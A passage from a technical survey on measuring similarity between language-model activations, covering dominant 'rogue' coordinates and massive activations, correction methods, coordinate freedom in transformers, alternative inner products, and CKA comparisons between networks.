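A large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs look most alike. To test whether the rogue dimensions also affected this ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines without the top coordinate and correlated them with the originals. In word2vec, the new cosines explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the old ones. They explained only 4.6 percent in layer 11 of BERT and 2.8 percent in XLNet's last layer, so one coordinate out of 768 largely determined which tokens seemed similar in those layers.

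The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

### Does "not" have the same direction in four languages?

The same problem affects current models, and correcting for it can move a result in either direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked whether six language models represent negation the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language they took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". A language's negation direction was the average difference between the activations of the negated and affirmative sentences.

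They then compared the four directions by cosine. In all three Gemma 3 models, the directions had one coordinate hundreds or thousands of times larger than the median. The table shows the average cosine between languages before and after they set this coordinate to zero, and the coordinate's share of each direction's squared length.

| Model | Share of squared length | Cosine before | Cosine after |
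|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

After the correction, all six models have almost the same average cosine. Without it, a researcher might conclude that larger Gemma models develop a nearly universal representation of negation and that the smallest one does not.

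A short formula explains why the cosine fell in one Gemma model and rose in another. Let p and q be the shares of squared length that the coordinate carries in two directions, and let c be the cosine over all the other coordinates. Then

cos(u, v) = ±√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) · c,

with a plus sign if the coordinate has the same sign in both. In Gemma 3 4B, p and q are both about 0.9. With c = 0.643, the formula gives 0.96, nearly all of it from the single coordinate. In Gemma 3 1B, the coordinate carries half the squared length in one language and almost none in another. With p = 0.527, q = 0.002 and c = 0.64, the cosine is at most 0.47. The coordinate makes one vector longer without adding much to the inner product, so it hides a similarity that the other coordinates have.

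Subtracting affirmative from negated activations cancelled anything the two had in common. The coordinate still dominated the result, so its value must have differed between the two sets of sentences. When a coordinate is thousands of times larger than the rest, even a small relative change in it can outweigh the changes in all the others.

Besides measuring cosines, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the negation direction could change a model's translations. They added it to the activations of the source sentence to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one, and counted a success only if the translation kept its other content. In Gemma 3 4B, the English direction inserted a negation into 98 percent of affirmative English sentences and removed it from 88 percent of negated ones. Random directions of the same length typically inserted no negations and removed at most 8 percent.

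Directions also worked across languages. In three of the six models, the English direction inserted negations into 93 to 100 percent of sentences in the other three languages and removed them from 88 to 99 percent. It also worked without retuning in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates of at least 85 percent in the three models tested. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent. Its French direction removed only 43 percent of English negations and 49 percent of Chinese ones, although its average cosine between languages was slightly higher than Gemma 3 4B's corrected value. So even a corrected cosine is a poor guide to how well a direction transfers.

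Finally, they deleted the dominant coordinate from the Gemma directions and repeated the interventions. Success rates changed by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on average, and never by more than 4. They concluded that the coordinate has no causal importance for negation. But they had also rescaled each shortened direction to its original length, which roughly tripled the remaining coordinates in the 4B model. The experiment shows that the interventions work without the dominant coordinate, but repeating it without the rescaling would show more clearly how much that coordinate had contributed.

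### The first token can swamp an average

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared pairs of words by averaging activations over tokens, and found cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones. This happened because the first token's activation was so large that it dominated the average whatever the words were. Cárdenas Piepereit then excluded the first token for all models that process text from left to right.

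Suppose a phrase has five tokens. The first has an activation of length 3,000 that points the same way in every phrase, and the other four have activations of length 50. Those four add up to a length of at most 200, so they can turn the average by at most 4 degrees. Two such phrases are therefore at most 8 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is at least 0.99, even if their other activations are unrelated.

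Leaving out the first token does not always solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the negated word or at the end of the sentence, and one coordinate still dominated their Gemma directions.

### How much do models differ?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared the last-token activations of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B, so a cosine of 0.5 would be well above average in Llama but well below average in Pythia. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracts each model's average before comparing models.

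The largest comparison, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), covers 21 models from five families. In the layers where languages seemed to share representations most, average cosine similarities ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. This anisotropy did not make the models work badly. The two families that transferred skills best from English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic.

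The average cosine similarity also depends on which activations are compared. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.74 in even the least anisotropic layer of Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2. This is far above the 0.2 that Schulte and Rügamer found for Llama 3.1. The models differ, but so do the inputs and perhaps the way the researchers pooled tokens. It also matters whether the tokens come from one prompt or are the last tokens of many prompts. Schulte and Rügamer point out that an earlier study found cosines rising through Llama's layers because it compared tokens within the same prompt, which influence one another.

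The most extreme example comes from Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics, and finds that their final states have cosines of about 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. When the same model's outputs were averaged over tokens, the mean cosine was 0.453, so Mamba's measured anisotropy depends on which vectors are compared.

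### When the first component shows vector length

A large coordinate can take over the first principal component too, but only if it varies, because PCA subtracts the mean.

Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B at the layers they examined. Capturing 98 percent of the variance took 3,477 of 4,096 components in OPT, but no more than two in Qwen3. OPT's activations share a large offset but vary in thousands of directions around it, while Qwen3's vary almost entirely in one or two.

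First tokens alone could cause a collapse like Qwen3's. Suppose one token in 30 is the first in its sentence and has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, while other tokens have values near zero there. That coordinate's variance is about 2 million. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has variance 1, the first component explains 99.8 percent of the total variance, and the plot shows first tokens in one place and all other tokens in another.

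The figure of 8,000 is realistic. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found peak values of about that size in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. The number of components needed to explain over 90 percent of the variance dropped suddenly to a handful in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, but declined gradually in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. A model's family is an unreliable guide, however, since Gemma 3 does have an extreme coordinate.

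*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used PCA to plot Gemma 3 4B's activations for 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical. The plot showed little about coherence, probably because one coordinate was far larger than all the others. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2 percent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activations. A dominant coordinate would produce this correlation, because a vector's length is then nearly equal to the size of that coordinate. After Lee scaled every activation to length 1, the first component's share of the variance dropped to 26.1 percent. A linear probe could still tell coherent statements from the rest at that layer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 (guessing gives 0.50), so the activations contained information about coherence in directions with too little variance to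 appear in the plot.

An automated measure can fail in the same way as a plot. Holmström and colleagues tested a score meant to measure how much languages share representations. It keeps the principal components that explain 98 percent of the variance, fits one normal distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90, which suggests that its languages overlap almost completely. But a classifier that used only the retained components identified the language no better than chance, while one that used the discarded directions was right 96 to 99 percent of the time. The languages seemed to overlap because PCA had removed the directions in which they differ.

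The score was also low for a model that probably shares representations across languages. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, scored 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English text, even though XGLM was much better at applying what it had learned in English to other languages. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours, using all the coordinates, correctly separated the two models.

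### Where do the large coordinates come from?

Recent papers call the extreme values massive activations, and the coordinates where they occur massive-activation dimensions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B. Up to layer 7, the first token's activation is about as large as any other. At layer 7, a normalisation step rescales the activation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The first token has large values in the coordinates with the largest weights. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then amplifies it to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the other tokens' activations and adds the result to the residual stream. Later layers add only small updates by comparison, so the first token's activation keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers. It is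 also nearly the same for different inputs.

In the next layer, attention heads start to give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight must still be assigned to some token.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarises both sides of the debate over whether massive activations are a useful part of the computation or a side effect of the transformer's design. Setting the largest few to zero makes a model collapse, which suggests that the model depends on them. But several small changes to the attention mechanism shrink them with little or no harm to the model's predictions.

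The first point can be reconciled with Timkey and van Schijndel's results if the large values matter mainly for attention. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. Little or no attention remains to be computed in the last layer, so removing the large values there would then have little effect. This account also fits Cárdenas Piepereit's experience that replacing the first token's activation halfway through a model ruined the rest of the generated text. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore made the replacement at the last token of the prompt instead.

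Vemula tested the side-effect theory with a modified transformer. In a standard transformer, the residual stream serves both as working memory and as the source of the final answer, and massive activations might be a makeshift way to protect information from being overwritten. Vemula split the stream into a scratch stream, which layers could write to and erase from, and a second stream, which layers could only add to and from which the model read its answer. Under the theory, massive activations should have been unnecessary in the second stream, but they appeared there in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, they were about a quarter as large, relative to the median coordinate, as in a standard transformer, but more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing writes to the second stream concentrated them further.

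Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The second stream gets its contents from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as a plain copy. The same coordinate was the largest in both streams, so the model may have just copied it from one to the other. Vemula also trained a comparison model with a modified attention mechanism. Its largest coordinate was equally small and did not tend to peak at the first token, yet the model predicted text about as well as the others. At this scale, at least, a model can do without large values at the first token.

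Shi and colleagues suggest that attention sinks are useful but stronger than they need to be, and their results give this some support. They weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the coordinates that the normalisation step amplifies most. Scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training.

The answer matters for removing these coordinates from a running model, but much less for interpreting a cosine. Even if the large values are essential to the model's attention, a cosine of 0.9 that comes from them is not evidence that two texts have similar meanings.

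### What each correction removes

The mildest correction is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs, as Ethayarajh did. Some researchers also divide by 1 minus that average. In the example with the shared value of 200, doing both turns 0.95 into (0.95 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91), or about 0.5, which is the cosine over the other coordinates. But the correction doesn't change the order of the pairs, so if a varying coordinate determines which pairs look most alike, it still does afterwards.

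Centring subtracts the average activation and so removes any constant offset. To see whether it has worked, researchers may check that the average cosine has dropped to zero, but this is a poor test. For independent random pairs, the average cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector:

E[cos(x, y)] = ‖E[x / ‖x‖]‖².

Centring moves the average to the origin, so the average cosine usually falls close to zero even if one coordinate still dominates every comparison. This happened in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the differences between pairs after centring. Centring also removes whatever the whole sample has in common. If every text is a formal letter, subtracting the average removes the model's representation of formality. The cosine between two activations therefore depends on which other texts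 the researcher collected.

Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate because of its scale. (Whitening removes correlations between coordinates as well, and amounts to choosing a different measure of distance.) However, a coordinate that hardly varies, and may contain only noise, then counts as much as one that the model uses heavily. First tokens can also distort the scaling. In the earlier example, where one token in 30 has a value of 8,000, the standard deviation of that coordinate is about 1,400. Dividing by it makes ordinary variation among the other tokens so small that the coordinate is effectively deleted for them. Excluding first tokens before calculating the standard deviations avoids this problem.

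Setting a coordinate to zero is easy to explain and check, but the researcher must decide which coordinates to remove. Size alone is a poor criterion. In Qwen3.5 9B, the largest coordinate of the negation directions was 166 times the median, but removing it changed the average cosine by only 0.001. Each coordinate's contribution to the cosines is a better criterion. Removing a coordinate also deletes any information it carries. Rogue dimensions often carry information about position and punctuation, and losing it is harmless in a study of word meaning but not in a study of how models track sentence boundaries.

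A related method, all-but-the-top, centres the data and removes the first few principal components. This gets rid of dominant directions that are spread over many coordinates, but it can also remove the main finding. In the emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first component was the axis from fear to joy, which all-but-the-top would have deleted. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this risk by removing components computed from emotionally neutral text.

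Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same activation, then correlates the ranks. The largest value gets the same rank whether it is 200 or barely above the next largest. In the opening example, the shared coordinate adds only about 0.0007 to the correlation. The method requires no averages from other texts, but it discards the sizes of the values, so a few large coordinates that carry meaning lose most of their influence. It also doesn't remove an offset spread over many coordinates. If each coordinate has its own typical value, even unrelated activations will have similar ranks.

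Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of these corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, so the results may not hold for single tokens. Standardising worked best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. All-but-the-top generally helped, but the improvement depended on how many components were removed, and no number helped much in GPT-2's last layer.

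After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. With raw cosines, they had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but this apparent loss came from a few coordinates. Earlier researchers had attributed it to those layers specialising in predicting the next word.

Timkey and van Schijndel could use human ratings to choose between corrections without looking at the pattern they hoped to find. Most claims about activations have no such standard to check against. A researcher who tries several corrections and reports the one with the clearest result can produce a pattern by selection, even if each correction is reasonable.

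## Is there a correct distance between activations?

The coordinates a network uses for its activations are partly arbitrary. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs, and two such networks can give very different cosines for the same pair of inputs. Using the raw activations is therefore partly arbitrary, as is standardising or whitening them before taking a cosine.

### The same outputs from different coordinates

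Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix D, replace h by Dh and replace W by WD⁻¹. Then

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh,

so the output is the same for every input. The inner product of two activations u and v, however, changes from uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv. Cosines are sure to survive only if D is a rotation, a reflection, a uniform rescaling or some combination of these.

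For example, let u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and let W = (2, 1). The outputs Wu and Wv are 3 and 1. If we triple the first coordinate of every activation and divide the first weight by 3, the activations become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The outputs are still 3 and 1, but the cosine rises from 0 to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. If two activations don't lie on the same line through the origin, some choice of D gives them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

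Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this kind of change to trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. The Jaccard overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours) averaged 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight members, so about 16 percent of neighbours changed, not the 28 percent Cain reports. In a classifier of colour photographs, cosines changed by only 0.05, and the overlap was again 0.72. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37 percent of the photographs got a new closest neighbour.

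Cain inserted D by hand between the hidden layer and the final classifier. Most networks could not produce Dh, because their hidden activations are the output of a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately, and a general D mixes coordinates. The experiment proves that a network's predictions don't determine its cosines, but not that training would produce the altered coordinates. Cain also notes that a transformer's design may restrict the choice of coordinates.

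### The dispute over cosine similarity

In some models, training does leave the coordinates free. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a simple kind of recommender system at Netflix. Its data are a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is an item's embedding, each row of XA is a user's embedding, and the inner product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. Engineers often use the cosine between two item embeddings to measure how similar the items are.

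Whether that cosine means anything depends on the penalty used in training to keep the model simple. One common penalty, λ‖ABᵀ‖², depends only on the product of the two matrices. Multiplying the columns of A by any positive numbers and dividing the columns of B by the same numbers changes the item cosines but not the predictions or the penalty. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of these numbers makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another common penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to the user and item embeddings separately. It determines the embeddings up to a rotation, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues add that a unique cosine may still be a poor measure of meaning.

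They proved this for linear models only, and merely expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault. If x and y have length 1, then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, so cosine and Euclidean distance rank all pairs in the same order. A model that must keep its embeddings at length 1 during training, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, can't rescale their coordinates freely, because the rescaled embeddings would no longer have length 1. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because an arbitrary rescaling may already have changed their directions. Bouhsine's rule is that a distance is meaningful only if the training objective rules out the coordinate changes that would alter it.

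Bouhsine's proof has a gap. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have length 1 and a cosine of −0.28. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which still have length 1 but a cosine of +0.28. But when there are at least as many embeddings as dimensions, and no special pattern among them, rescaling the coordinates always changes at least one length, so the conclusion holds in practice.

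The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues recommend training with cosine similarity as one remedy, and Bouhsine agrees that cosine similarity can mislead in deep networks whose training did not constrain it. Large language models are trained to predict tokens, and that objective does not include the cosine between two activations, so any case for using cosines on their activations has to come from the architecture.

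### How much freedom does a transformer have?

Transformers normalise activations before each layer uses them, which removes most of the freedom to transform the residual stream without changing the model's output. The most common method today, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its length, multiplies it by √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A rotation Q doesn't change an activation's length, so dividing Qh by its length gives the same result as dividing h by its length and then rotating it, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. A general matrix D changes some activations' lengths more than others', and no fixed weight matrix can undo a scaling that varies between activations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a paper on extracting weights from commercial models, sets out this argument. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for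 Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used the freedom to rotate activations to align independently trained models, with a single rotation for the whole residual stream.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) showed that if the RMSNorm gains stay separate from the other weights, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave the model's output unchanged. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix allows all rotations again. Sweeney tested reorderings on seven models, with sign flips where the architecture allows them, and the output scores changed by at most 0.00013. All of these changes, including the rotations, preserve cosine similarities in the residual stream.

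Rotations don't preserve individual coordinates, so a rotation can spread a rogue dimension over thousands of them. Rank correlation and standardising might then no longer correct for it.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates. This singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, so a general rotation can change the model's output even if the weights are adjusted to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also creates an ambiguity that RMSNorm doesn't, because adding the same number to every coordinate of a residual-stream activation changes its cosines but not GPT-2's output, since each layer subtracts the number again. Subtracting each activation's own mean before taking cosines removes this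 ambiguity.

Other parts of a transformer have far more freedom. An attention head computes a query W_Q x for one token and a key W_K y for another, and uses their inner product to decide how much attention to pay. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse transpose) leaves every such inner product unchanged:

(ΛW_Q x)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀW_K y) = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y).

But the cosine between two keys can take almost any value. Theus and colleagues describe the same freedom for the matrices that compute a head's values and write its output.

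| Where the researcher records the vector | Changes that leave the output the same | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (RMSNorm) | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| Just after a normalisation layer's gains | Also a separate rescaling of each coordinate | No |
| Neurons of a plain GELU feed-forward layer | Reorderings | Yes |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible map, or fewer with rotary position embeddings | No |
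| Values | Any invertible map | No |
| Unembedding vectors | Many invertible maps | Usually not |

The second row is easy to overlook. Doubling one normalisation gain and halving the weights that multiply that component in the next matrices leaves the output unchanged, but it changes every cosine between activations recorded after the gain and before those matrices. A study should therefore report whether it recorded activations before or after normalisation.

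The last row concerns the end of the network. A language model has an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y coming next is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)), where λ is the final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that for any invertible matrix A and vector β, replacing γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The term with β adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't single out one inner product. In a real transformer, the final normalisation rules out some choices of A but still allows each coordinate to be rescaled separately. Models that use one table both to look up input tokens and score output tokens, as GPT-2 does,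 have even less freedom, because the table's vectors also enter the residual stream.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a practical example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in long conversations, discards stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could make KeyDiff discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works well, but object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys.

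Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a model's trained weights is a fact about that model. But they argue that it is a fact about one training run, and that researchers who want to claim more should show that the geometry is stable across runs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may provide some stability. Among all pairs W_Q and W_K that give the same attention scores, the pairs with the smallest total squared weights differ only by a rotation, which leaves the cosines between keys unchanged. A strong enough penalty would therefore make those cosines well defined, but they would partly reflect a training setting that has nothing to do with what the keys represent.

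The argument from free coordinates is therefore only a weak objection to using cosines in the residual stream. A good measure must be unchanged by rotation, as cosines are, but this isn't enough. The next layer may amplify some directions and be unaffected by others, so two pairs of activations with the same cosine can differ greatly in their effect on the output.

### Four inner products

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the ordinary inner product, all of the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The cosine becomes

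cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv).

| Inner product | M | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | The identity matrix | Rotations of the residual stream don't affect it |
| Whitened (Mahalanobis) | Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations | No direction dominates because of its variance |
| Causal | Σ_γ⁻¹, where Σ_γ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors | Concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular |
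| Atomic | (FFᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of F are learned feature vectors | The basic units of a representation should be perpendicular and equally long |

Whitening solves the problem of free coordinates completely. If D changes every activation, the covariance changes from Σ to DΣDᵀ, and

(Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

In the earlier example, suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the activations have variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The whitened cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is then (1/4 − 1)/(1/4 + 1) = −0.6. Tripling the first coordinate raises its variance to 36, and the whitened cosine of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (9/36 − 1)/(9/36 + 1), which is again −0.6.

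As with centring, though, the result depends on the sample. If a different collection of texts had variance 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, the same two activations would have a whitened cosine of +0.6. Like standardising, whitening also magnifies small variations. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest. (Cain's formula for Σ doesn't subtract the mean activation. With a large shared offset, this gives a different result from the usual covariance.)

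Park and colleagues instead started by requiring that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. English versus French and male versus female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable. A causal inner product is any inner product that meets this requirement.

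To find one, they assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. If so, the covariance of the unembedding vectors is diagonal in a basis of separable concepts, and using its inverse as the inner product makes those concepts perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) equivalently multiplies each unembedding vector by Σ_γ^(−1/2) and then uses ordinary inner products.

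The assumption is about the vocabulary list, where a rare code fragment counts as much as "the", so the distance depends partly on which tokens the tokeniser contains. The justification is strongest at the output, and using the same matrix at a middle layer needs a further argument. The definition makes certain concepts perpendicular, so finding them perpendicular is weak evidence about the model.

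In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wanted an inner product for a network's hidden layers. They start from the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder, which they call atoms. Let the columns of F be the atoms and let the matrix M define the inner product. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, requiring the atoms to be perpendicular with length 1 means FᵀMF = I, which gives M = (FFᵀ)⁻¹. Usually there are many more atoms than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and Hu and colleagues require them only to be nearly perpendicular.

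On average, atoms meet that weaker requirement almost automatically. If N atoms span d dimensions and have equal lengths under the atomic inner product, the root-mean-square cosine between them is about √[(1 − d/N)/d], whatever the atoms are. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.019, slightly below the 0.021 expected for random vectors. Only the largest cosines can therefore distinguish a good dictionary from a random one, and Hu and colleagues use the upper part of the distribution in their measure of how distinguishable the atoms are. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with manual ratings of how consistent the atoms' meanings were. But it also depends on how many atoms are active at once, so the correlation doesn't isolate the benefit of the inner product.

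Another weakness of the atomic inner product is that it depends on Euclidean distance through the autoencoder's training. Applying D to both the activations and the atoms leaves it unchanged, as with the whitened inner product. But Yao and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders learn by minimising a Euclidean reconstruction error, which only rotations and reflections preserve. A new autoencoder trained on the changed activations would generally learn different atoms.

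Besides choosing an inner product, a researcher has to consider what kinds of vectors to compare. When activations are multiplied by the matrix D, the difference v between two activations is also multiplied by D, but the weights w of a linear probe are multiplied by D⁻ᵀ. The cosine between w and v is therefore meaningful only where the allowed changes are rotations, as in the residual stream. The dot product wᵀv is the same for every D, and it equals the change in the probe's output when v is added to an activation.

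None of the four is correct in general. Whitening, the causal inner product and a fixed set of atoms all give results that don't depend on the coordinates, so researchers can't use that property to choose between them. For the residual stream, the Euclidean cosine is a reasonable default once the researcher has dealt with dominant directions. If a similarity is high under one inner product and low under another, the claim should include the name of the inner product.

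### Comparing two networks

Two networks may have different numbers of dimensions, so no single inner product covers both. Researchers instead run both on the same n inputs and ask whether the inputs have the same arrangement in each. The most widely used score is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

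CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the cosine between the two networks' tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activations doesn't change it.

A score can ignore too many changes of coordinates. Canonical correlation analysis gives a score that ignores every invertible one. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and others that if the networks have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, an invertible map can usually turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other, so every pair of networks gets the same score.

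CKA has its own problem with high dimensions, because unrelated networks don't score zero. If we shuffle the inputs of one network so that the rows no longer correspond, the average CKA is exactly

√(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1),

where r is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², computed from the variances λᵢ along the principal components. It measures how many directions carry substantial variance. For independent random activations with equal variance in all d dimensions, the formula gives about d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.80.

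A few extreme activations can also dominate the score. If two unrelated networks each have 1,000 random activations in 100 dimensions, with a typical length of 10, their CKA is about 0.09. If one input has an activation of length 200 in both networks, as a first token easily might, the CKA rises to about 0.90. Two identical networks have a CKA of 1, but stretching one activation to length 200 in only one of them lowers it to about 0.27, even though the other 999 activations still match.

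Even without these problems, a high CKA may have nothing to do with learning. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) trained 25 small GPT-2 models on English children's stories, Python, C, assembly language or machine code, and compared their activations on 243 English sentences. Two untrained models with different random weights had a mean CKA of 0.67 over the last eight of their twelve layers. Models trained on the same corpus from different starting points scored from 0.69 (assembly) to 0.90 (stories). Models trained on Python scored only 0.50 against models trained on C, which is lower than the score for the two untrained models.

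High dimensionality explains only part of the 0.67. The untrained models had participation ratios of 62 to 83, so shuffling the sentences would give a CKA of roughly 0.26 to 0.34. Most of the rest probably comes from the inputs. Parra gave the models each sentence with the earlier text of its passage, so the inputs for neighbouring sentences shared most of their words, and even a random network tends to give similar activations to similar texts. The 0.67 comes from a single pair of untrained models, but it shows why a shuffled comparison isn't enough to measure what training contributed. Researchers also need the score for untrained networks on the same inputs.

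### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' size and performance.

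*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons to expect such a rise by chance. Larger models are wider, which raises the CKA of unrelated networks. They are also deeper, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 100.

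Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. To correct the scores, they shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the scores for all pairs of layers, and took the highest, as they had for the real data. Repeating this many times gave a threshold τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below τ. If τ is 0.8, for example, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

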